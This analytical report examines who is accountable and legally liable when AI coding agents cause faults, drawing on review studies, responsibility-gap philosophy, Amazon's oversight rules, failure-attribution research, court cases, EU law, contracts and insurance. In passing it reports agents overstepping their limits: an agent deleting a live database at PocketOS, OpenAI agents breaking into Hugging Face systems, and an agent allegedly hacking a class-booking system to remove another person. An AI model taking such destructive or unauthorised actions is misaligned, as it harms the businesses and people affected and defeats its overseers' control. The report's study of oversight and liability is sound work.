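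A stronger test would compare the effort spent reviewing each change with the faults later found in it. A 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK found that participation in review predicts defects after release in human-written code, as Bodkin and colleagues note. Kraishan has data on both reviews and reverts of agents' code but does not test whether one predicts the other. In that data, the revert rate within 90 days of merging was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people, with the other agents close to the human rate. These rates are based on commit messages about each change's most-edited file, so they may include reverts of other people's work on the same file.

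Codex thus had both the fewest review records and the lowest revert rate. Developers may give Codex simpler tasks, and a project that does not review a change may also be slower to notice what is wrong with it, so the low revert rate does not show that Codex's changes don't need review. He and colleagues could not settle the question either, because the company's data did not include its issue tracker or release records, where customer-reported faults would appear.

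## Who answers inside a company when a wrong change has passed every check?

Reverts and bug fixes show that somebody repaired a fault, but not who should have prevented it. At the online shop, an agent wrote both the edit and its test, an AI reviewer raised no objection, and an employee approved and merged the change. When the customers in Vancouver complain, the shop's managers will want to know who is accountable, which can mean at least four things.

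### Four meanings of "accountable"

A person can be accountable for a failure because they caused it, had a duty to prevent it, have to explain it, or have to bear its consequences. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). In his example of a lost ship, a storm can be responsible for the loss in the causal sense, while the captain is responsible for the safety of everyone on board.

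| | Part in causing the fault | Duty to prevent it | What they can explain | Cost they bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who made the request | Named no time zone | To say what the shop wants | What "midnight" meant | Perhaps some criticism |
| Agent | Wrote the edit and the test | None | Little that anyone can rely on | None |
| Automated reviewer | Raised no objection | None | Little that anyone can rely on | None |
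| Employee who approved and merged | Let the change go live | To review it | What they read first | Perhaps most of the blame |
| Managers | Let one agent write code and test | To choose adequate checks | Why these checks seemed enough | Perhaps some criticism |
| The shop as a company | Acted through its staff and tools | To treat its customers fairly | Whatever its records show | Refunds and lost sales |

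The agent most directly caused the fault, but it cannot hold a duty or pay a refund. It can produce an explanation on request, but the "confession" from the agent at PocketOS after the deletion there was weak evidence of why that agent had acted. The company pays the refunds even if all its employees did their jobs well.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in a 2007 paper as a relationship in which someone must justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. By this standard, the person named in an approval field is accountable only if someone later asks what they checked and can act on the answer.

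### Could nobody be responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for some of the things a learning machine does. In his view, people can fairly answer for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about what it will do and have enough control over it. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so nobody meets these conditions for some of its actions. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

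Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. The shop's agent may not do that, but his argument does not depend heavily on it, because nobody wrote the rule that led the agent to choose London time or could have predicted that choice with confidence.

The argument is weaker on what people need to know. The approver could not have foreseen this particular mistake, but the managers could easily have foreseen mistakes of this kind. Agents fill in missing details, and an agent that tests its own work may repeat the same assumptions in the tests. A company that expects some share of passing changes to be wrong knows that it will release faulty ones, even though it cannot say which. If responsibility requires only that people could have foreseen the kind of error, Matthias's gap covers only new kinds of failure. The deletion of a live database may have been new when it first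 happened, but it was hardly new after several companies had reported it.

### Too many people, or the nearest one

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. This problem can arise without a machine, and the shop would also have it if a contractor had written the code.

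Thompson preferred to judge responsibility by what each person contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance excuses only those who had no reason to know better. He rejected placing all responsibility on the person at the top, who may have had nothing to do with the decision. He also rejected spreading it over the whole organisation, because that lets individuals escape responsibility.

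This works fairly well at the shop. The approver can say the tests passed. That is a good excuse if they thought a colleague had written the tests, but a poor one if they knew the agent had. The employee who made the request can say nobody asked which midnight they meant. A contractor might have asked, or could have explained later why they didn't. With an agent in the contractor's place, the shop loses one of the people Thompson would have questioned, and those who remain know less about how the change came about.

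In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, blame tends to fall on the person nearest to it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in confusing conditions, but much of the later discussion concerned their errors.

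The nearest person at the shop is the approver, whose name is on the change. How far Elish's idea applies depends on how much control the approver had. An approver who had ten minutes to review a few changed lines and a list of passed tests, and did not know the shop had customers in Canada, could have done little. But an approver who knew about those customers and had time to ask about the time zone did have control, and blaming that person would not be scapegoating.

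### The reply that there is no gap

Some philosophers deny that machines create any responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover harm involving AI. A simpler version of this reply, inside a company, is that managers are responsible because they chose the agent, gave it access to the code and decided which checks a change must pass. They could have required a human-written test for anything that affects prices, or told the approver to compare each change with the original request. On this view, the agent's unpredictability is no excuse, because it was known when they chose to use the agent.

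The reply is strongest where managers also decide how much time people have for review. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, an approver might miss a fault because the review queue is too long, which would be partly the result of management's target for more pull requests.

But managers can be responsible for the process without being responsible for every fault that gets through it. The shop's managers should explain why one agent could write both the code and the test. They cannot say why this edit used London time, and they may have had good reasons to think the checks were adequate. Even if they had tested the agent carefully, limited what it could change and asked a competent person to review its work, a fault could still have got through without anybody deserving blame. The shop would still owe its customers a refund for such an accident.

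*Four Responsibility Gaps with AI* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) treats the gap as several distinct problems, including who is to blame and who must give the public an account, so a company can solve one and still have another. The shop's case is an example. The company can settle in advance who must prevent faults and who pays for them, and failing to do so is an ordinary management failure. It can do much less about the explanation, because no person made the choice that went wrong. The no-gap reply therefore seems right about duty and cost but too optimistic about explanation.

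### Amazon and the engineers' settings

Amazon's response to the Kiro interruption shows how the four meanings can be confused. Amazon blamed "user error", not AI. According to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), the company called the agent's involvement "coincidental". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts and that it had broader permissions than the engineers expected.

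The last point makes "user error" harder to interpret. If the engineers who ran Kiro had set those permissions themselves, they controlled them and had a duty to get them right. If somebody else had set them, or if the settings were hard to understand, the "user" who made the error may not have been the person who used the agent. Amazon did not distinguish between these people in its statement. In either case, Amazon had a duty of its own as the employer, the cloud operator and the maker of Kiro.

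In an opinion piece, the trade outlet Business of Tech (2026) objected that a company can't sell autonomous action as a feature and then leave all the consequences to whoever configured the environment. This goes too far if it means that configuration doesn't matter, because a person who gives any tool unnecessary access to a live system has made a mistake. But an agent is valuable partly because it chooses its own way to a goal, so a provider that sells this ability also has some duty to limit the damage when the agent chooses badly.

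Elish's theory fits Amazon's wording better than its actions. The word "user" points to the nearest person, but neither of Amazon's two statements about outages names anyone, and both describe changes to the company's own practices. In March, while blaming a user, Amazon also conceded that its own systems had let an error spread too far, which is an admission about its duty to prevent harm.

### The disputed sign-off rule

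Amazon denies the Financial Times's report that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the report before the denial, and some later accounts omit the denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary for business leaders, presents additional senior reviews at Amazon as fact and recommends the practice.

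A second report describes a different rule. According to NDTV, citing a Business Insider article based on internal documents, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review a change, and use an internal tool to document it and get it approved. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called the measures temporary and said they would add "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the shopping site.

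The first rule requires extra approval when a less experienced engineer uses AI, while the second requires it for important systems, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Amazon could truthfully deny having the first rule while applying the second. That would explain part of the conflict, but not why the Financial Times described a rule specifically about AI and junior staff.

The second rule also looks easier to enforce. A company knows which of its systems take payments, but it often can't tell how much of a change an AI tool wrote. A rule that slows down AI-assisted changes also gives engineers a reason not to mention the tool. The second rule would have covered the shop's mistake if discount codes counted as important. A rule for junior staff would have missed it if a senior employee had made the request.

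### Does a signature add scrutiny or only a name?

A senior engineer may have knowledge that the agent and a junior colleague lack, such as which customers live abroad. Answering for the result can also make people more careful. In another simulated flight experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told participants that they would have to justify some part of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not help in the same way.

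The experiment suggests that the effect of a signature depends on what the signer has to justify, although it did not involve code. A senior engineer has a reason to read the change if they expect questions about missed faults, but a reason to simply approve it if their manager asks only why the queue is so long.

A signature also adds less when the signer has little time to review the change. In April 2026, the average developer at the firm that He and colleagues studied opened about 44 pull requests. A senior engineer who had to approve every change by five such developers would face about 220 a month, or ten each working day. At 20 minutes each, that would take more than three hours a day. At 42 minutes, the average for unaided reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, it would take seven hours. The programs in that experiment may have been larger than a typical change, but a rule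 that covers all AI-assisted work could still force senior engineers to review full-time or approve changes without reading them.

Requiring a second approval can also make the first reviewer less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60 of every 100 faults and misses 40. If a senior engineer then catches 30% of those, only 28 get through. But if the first reviewer relaxes because somebody else will look, and catches only 43, the senior engineer receives 57 faults and misses about 40 of them. Two people have then approved each change, but about as many faults get through as with one reviewer. Nobody has measured these effects for AI-assisted changes, so the example only illustrates how the benefit of a second approval could disappear.

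Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, expects people to get worse at approving agents' actions the more they do it. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes him as saying that they will "do a good job" at first, then an okay job and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after many false ones. The comparison is only an analogy, and the GitHub records that seem to show such a decline could also reflect better code. Hembree adds that Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument, because customers can run more agents if people don't have to approve each action.

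Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which a named person answers for an agent's work even when nobody approves each step. If his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he says, "that's still my responsibility". This has an advantage over approval at the end, because the person who starts an agent can decide beforehand what it may access or change. It is fair as long as that person has that choice. An engineer whose company requires the use of an agent, sets its permissions centrally and demands more output could be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, with no approver to share the blame.

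The memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) tells engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible and says that long-term outcomes are the best measure of their performance. By that standard, an engineer could not excuse a bad result by blaming the tool. But the memo also says that outcomes can arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends, and that some teams have counted AI usage or code changes instead. An engineer who merges many changes may therefore look productive long before anybody connects one of them to a fault.

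A sign-off rule can add scrutiny only if changes cannot bypass it. NDTV reports that, according to Amazon's internal documents, the 5 March outage followed a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If so, a stricter rule about who must approve changes would have made no difference unless the release system also blocked unapproved changes.

A company could check whether senior engineers properly review changes before signing them off by tracking how often they send one back and whether their reasons concern what the change does or only its style. It could also submit a few changes with known faults and count how many are rejected. An approver who never rejects anything may have excellent colleagues, but should at least be able to say what they checked.

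### Who owns the code afterwards?

Someone must also maintain a merged change and answer questions about it for as long as the company uses it. Developers call this ownership, and reviewers seem to worry about it more when an agent wrote the code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. The person who wrote the prompt, the person who submitted the change and the future maintainers may be different people, and each may expect one of the others to understand the code.

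The doubling is a clear difference because the same people answered both questions. Still, only a minority expressed this concern, and the survey recorded what people say would make them pause, not how often they do. In *On Autopilot?*, AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code passed faster, so behaviour on GitHub may well differ. That study looked at who wrote the existing code, not who will maintain the change, but it suggests that reviewers may not always act on this concern.

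Alami and colleagues interviewed 16 software engineers and then observed groups reviewing code, first with colleagues and then with a language model's help. As Rahman and colleagues summarise the study, peer review can turn an author's individual responsibility into collective accountability, but using a language model as the reviewer challenges the reciprocity this depends on. An author who explains a doubtful choice to a colleague may lose that colleague's respect, but does not face that risk with a language model.

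The study included only 16 interviews and a few simulated sessions, so it shows how this can happen but not how common it is. The shop, though, had little collective accountability to begin with. An agent wrote the change and a tool reviewed it, so the person who merged it was the first to take responsibility for it, and did so alone.

Some open-source projects now state who must take that responsibility. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined, as Rahman and colleagues report in their other paper on the survey. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Some projects also make the human contributor responsible for understanding and maintaining the code. A company can adopt this rule more easily because it knows who its employees are and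 can reassign their work when they leave.

The evidence on who takes the blame inside companies comes mainly from a vendor, CloudBees. *When AI-generated code breaks production, can you trace who approved it?* (2026) reports the company's own survey of enterprise technology leaders. When AI-generated code fails in production, 46% said the chief technology officer or the vice president of engineering is responsible, and 7% held the developer who shipped the change accountable. Only 12% had a dedicated AI governance team.

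If these answers are accurate, blame moves up the organisation more often than it falls on the person closest to the failure, contrary to what Elish's theory predicts. But the respondents were technology leaders, and they may have described who has to deal with the failure rather than who gets blamed. A vice president can formally take responsibility while the engineer who merged the change gets a bad performance review. The survey would need separate questions about who had the duty, who gave the explanation and who suffered the consequences, and it would need to include developers.

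CloudBees also reports that 93% had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56% always enforced it. Exceptions make responsibility harder to assign, because an approver who skipped a step can say that everyone does, while a manager can say that the rule was clear. CloudBees sells software for recording release approvals and gives no sample size in the article, so the exact percentages deserve caution.

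### What tracing a failure requires

Before managers can judge anyone fairly, they have to reconstruct what happened. CloudBees suggests what each role should be able to show afterwards. A developer should be able to say why they proposed the change, a reviewer what they checked, a tester what the tests could have caught, and a release manager what went live and on whose approval. The list is sensible whether or not a company buys the product, but it assumes that people did the work. When an agent wrote the change, the company also needs records that a person would not have needed:

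- the original request and any standing instructions, in the exact words that the agent received;
- the version of the model and of the harness, since the same request may produce a different result after an update;
- every action and its result, including files the agent read and commands that failed;
- who or what wrote each test, and which version of the code it ran on;
- what the automated reviewer could see, and what the approver opened before approving.

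The shop could use these records to find out within an hour or so that the request named no time zone, that the agent never asked for one, that the same agent wrote the test, and that the reviewer saw only the changed lines. Without them, it would have only a faulty line of code and the name of the person who merged it, who would probably take the blame.

The records must also show whether a person or an agent acted. If an agent uses an engineer's login, its actions look like the engineer's own. Amazon gives agents separate identities and logs their actions as taken on behalf of a named person, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. The company can then tell what the agent did and whom to ask about it.

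A company cannot recover records it did not save, just as Rodrigues could not re-score the June runs. Cloud companies and providers also hold some of them, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion.

Even complete records may contain no obviously wrong step. CloudBees gives the example of a changed time limit that passes review and testing in its own service, then breaks another service that relied on the old value. Each record is correct. The fault lies in the connection between the services, which nobody was assigned to check, so whoever divided up the work has to explain the failure.

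### Can software find the step that went wrong?

An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the step that caused a failure. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues gave the task its usual definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). An action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed. If several actions qualify, the earliest counts, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent.

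In one study, people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Language models then tried to identify both by reading the whole record at once, judging it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. Reading everything at once worked better for finding the agent, and going step by step worked better for finding the step. The best methods identified the correct agent in 53.5% of failures and the correct step in 14.2%.

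Later methods did better on the same failures. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), a model infers what caused an error, proposes a correction and predicts whether the run would have succeeded with it. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 16.7% to 47.5% for automatically designed teams of agents, and from 12.1% to 29.3% for more complex teams that people had designed. *AgenTracer* (2025) used planted errors and corrected replays to train a small model for the task, and that model outperformed much larger general models. Newer models may do better still, but accuracy at these levels is useful only for deciding where a person should look first.

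In a more practical test of REPA, the method for predicting how errors spread, repairing the agent it selected restored almost all the accuracy lost to deliberate damage. REPA learns from many paired runs, so a company can use it to find the agent that most needs attention, but it is less suited to explaining why one particular change went wrong.

All these methods start from a run already known to have failed, but the shop's run looked like a success until customers complained. They also concern only the first of the four meanings, having caused the harm. Choosing the earliest error is a convention, and a rule that chose the last action that could have prevented the failure would select the approval instead of the edit.

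Under Shaokun Zhang and colleagues' definition, the shop would identify the agent's edit as the error, because using the right time zone there would have prevented the complaints. It could not identify the employee's request or the managers' decision to let one agent write both the code and the test, because neither is an action by an agent. A company that relied only on a tool based on this definition might replace the agent and keep the process that let its mistake through.

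## Who is legally liable, and what do contracts and insurance cover?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court awarding compensation must order a human or organisation to pay. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, starts from this rule in its non-binding July 2026 statement on AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with such harms without a new liability regime for AI.

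In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it, not an agent. This makes the deployer's position worse, because an employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who did something entirely outside the job, but a deployer has no such defence for a tool. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, nevertheless expects American courts to ask the questions they ask about human agents, such as what the company authorised and what it led others to believe.

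Who pays for a loss depends largely on who is claiming. Customers usually have a contract with the deployer, but third parties have none. A deployer that loses money through its own agent has to seek compensation from its provider or insurer.

### A customer misled by a chatbot

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, but the policy on that page did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week and got no refund.

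The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Moffatt proved all of these. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference in fares and the rest for interest and fees.

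Air Canada argued, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and rejected the idea. Many retellings, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, present the tribunal's wording as Air Canada's own claim.

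The ruling is less useful on what counts as reasonable care. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal mostly explained why a customer should not have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also did not submit the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. In a 2024 message to other academics, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" and thought the problem "rather superficially analyzed". A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still argue that it took reasonable care.

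The Vancouver customer who lost her discount at the online shop has a different kind of claim. If the shop's website promised the discount until midnight in her time zone, the shop broke a promise. Contract law generally holds a company to its promises however careful it was, so it would not matter that the change passed its tests. Her main obstacle is that a lost discount is rarely worth taking to a tribunal.

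### Contracts that an agent makes

American law has covered automated contracts since Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates an action or responds to records without human review at the time, which seems broad enough to include today's AI agents. According to Baker McKenzie, courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract can bind a company even if no human reviewed it.

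Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that tells its agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each. The agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, so the company has orders for $100,000 instead of $1,000. The seller would point out that the company gave the agent its account and means of payment. The company would reply that it never authorised the other 990 chairs.

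The statutes leave courts to decide when an agent's action is attributable to the company. Ordinary contract law might help the buyer if the seller knew, or should have known, that the orders were unintended, and a thousand orders for single chairs do look like a mistake. That rule is harder to apply when the seller also uses an AI agent and no human saw the orders.

A company may also have to honour an excessive refund promised by its customer-support agent. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound when its own conduct leads someone to reasonably believe that an agent may act for it. A refund limit that appears only in the agent's instructions would be a poor defence against a customer who could not have known about it.

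### California's bar on one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law applies to both providers and deployers but does not make them automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove a case, and Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (others' share of the blame).

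If a car-rental firm had sued PocketOS in California over lost bookings, PocketOS could not have defended itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete the storage volume. But it could have argued that Railway contributed to the loss by not delaying the deletion, or that nobody could have expected a token created for web domains to delete a database.

Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable may be a weaker defence than it appears. The Business Times explains that the defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and deletions by agents are no longer new.

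### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

He could do so because federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, to continue. According to the plaintiffs, the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. On this theory, the legal agent is Workday itself, not its software. Workday denies the claims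 and told The Spokesman-Review that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

Control is the difficult part of the theory. A principal normally directs its agent, yet employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. Chang would not extend the theory to vendors that merely supply a tool, such as a database without scoring. The argument is persuasive for hiring software, but it depends on statutes that explicitly mention agents, so it would not by itself make the provider of a coding agent liable for a faulty checkout page.

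The case has grown considerably but has not reached trial. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, but just over 15,000 people have joined the action. In June 2026, she also let claims under California's employment law continue, including those of applicants who neither lived nor sought work in the state. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, she accepted that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination.

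In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of applicants in claims over race, sex, age and disability. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that the cost and complexity of the case would make individual lawsuits unrealistic. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked the judge to undo the age collective. According to Boursorama's French-language report, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, so no common evidence could settle everyone's claim. It also argues that most customers never used one of the three features in dispute. The judge will hear the question in March 2027.

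No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. Courts also disagree on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. HR Dive reports that Workday cites two federal appeals courts that held they cannot. The California district court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017.

### Strangers without a contract

Mobley had no contract with Workday, but a statute gave him a claim. Most people who have no contract with the defendant must rely on negligence and show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss. American and English courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. A supplier that loses sales because a retailer's AI agent broke the ordering system may therefore have no claim unless its contract provides one.

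Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian whose agent, asked to get him into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A court could divide responsibility among the user, the company that deployed the agent, the model's maker and the cloud provider. Lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK taskforce expects makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, which would leave the deployer as the obvious target.

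Computer-crime laws are hard to apply to agents because they generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. A private claim under the main federal statute also requires a loss of at least $5,000. Two lawsuits may test other legal grounds. After OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general brought a separate case. OpenAI is contesting the non-profit's claim. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, not yet law, that would expose both the builders and the business users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking.

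A deployer can also face legal action for sending an agent to a website where its user has an account. In March 2026, a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from entering customers' Amazon accounts, which it did with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The order is on hold during an appeal. If the court's reasoning is upheld, a company whose purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's site may need the supplier's permission as well as its own employee's.

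### What EU law adds

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay for damage caused by defective products whether or not they were careless. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and takes effect through each member state's national law.

Companies will gain little from it as claimants, because only natural persons can claim. They can seek compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The rules exclude purely financial losses, property used exclusively for work, and data used even partly for work. PocketOS could not have recovered anything for its missing bookings, and a customer could not claim for a lost discount. A person might well succeed if an agent deleted family photographs from their home computer.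 The claim would normally be against the provider, although a deployer that substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's liability.

In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal for claims based on fault, so anyone the directive doesn't cover depends mainly on national contract and negligence law.

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct and does not compensate anyone, but it is one of the few laws to mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and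 keep its logs for at least six months.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since Singh, Sovrano and colleagues found no supported effect of an AI label on reviewers' decisions in their experiment. Requiring that overseers have real authority and suitable training seems more likely to change outcomes.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their health insurance. The category also includes AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys. A coding agent that maintains an online shop is in neither group. If a coding agent changes recruitment software, that software must meet the rules, but the agent probably does not become high-risk just by writing the code. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed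 uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When the deployer's own agent causes the loss

A company whose AI agent deletes its database can try to recover the cost from the provider. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports the taskforce's view that, in disputes between businesses, the chain of contracts will often matter most and negligence cases may be rare.

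Those contracts tend to favour the provider. Many are old agreements written for passive, predictable software, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026). Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains what providers typically promise under English law. The law implies a promise of reasonable care and skill unless the contract replaces it. Some providers promise to follow good industry practice, which might include testing before release and logging incidents. Both promises concern how the provider develops and runs the agent. Providers seldom guarantee accurate output, and their terms usually leave that risk with the customer. A provider could therefore fulfil its contract even if its agent deleted the customer's data.

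The updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI developers make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that customers seek an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses or claims, for unauthorised actions by the agent. A small company that accepts standard terms online has little chance of getting one. Many indemnities cover only claims by outsiders, not the customer's own lost sales.

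Frankfurt Kurnit also expects vendors to make human oversight a condition of the agreement. The firm studied by He and colleagues left nearly a third of its changes unreviewed. A company that did the same after agreeing to review everything would be in breach for each of those changes, and the provider would surely say so in a dispute.

Even if the provider broke its contract, the contract usually caps the damages a customer can recover. Software contracts often set the cap at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and many exclude lost profits. Mayer Brown expects customers to try to get past such caps by claiming gross negligence, which is a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake.

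Delta Air Lines has sued CrowdStrike for gross negligence. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 and put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed the claim to go ahead. The judge assumed Delta's allegations were true and did not decide whether they were. A customer whose provider's agent caused a similar outage would probably have to argue gross negligence too.

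In April 2026, the technology news site The Register asked large software vendors who is responsible when an agent's bad decision costs a business money. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), Microsoft and SAP declined to comment, and Workday, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Oracle did not respond. Enterprise DNA sees the silence as a sign of where liability stands, but that may be reading too much into it. Companies often ignore reporters' questions about legal risk, and a vendor's position on liability is in its contracts.

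### What insurance may cover

*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a law firm that represents policyholders, reviews the insurance policies a company might already hold. It focuses on agents that attack other businesses, but much of it also applies to accidents.

| Policy | What it typically covers | Difficulty after an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Intrusions and malicious code, sometimes also "system failure" | An agent with valid access is not an intruder, so the company needs system-failure cover |
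| Errors and omissions | Claims that the company did its work badly | The claimant has to show a wrongful act by the company |
| General liability | Claims by outsiders, mainly for injury or property damage | AI exclusions, and most purely financial losses fall outside |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers handled risks badly or misled shareholders | AI exclusions and exclusions for misconduct |

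Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Stewarts warns against wording that applies whenever AI played any part in causing a loss. After an incident in which an Amazon engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki, Amazon said the real cause was unrelated to AI. Under a broad exclusion, an insurer could still refuse to pay for such an incident by pointing to the advice.

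Many policies also exclude intentional acts. The agent at PocketOS chose to delete the volume, at least in the everyday sense, but nobody at the company wanted it to. Stewarts argues that intent is a state of the human mind, so an insurer should not treat an agent's choice as the company's deliberate wrongdoing. Courts have not yet settled this question.

Whether an insurer pays anything can depend on how it counts events. Suppose a company's agent makes 40 wrong payments of $20,000 each, and the policy has a deductible of $25,000 per event. If the payments count as one event because they share a cause, the insurer covers $775,000 of the $800,000. If they count as 40 events, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

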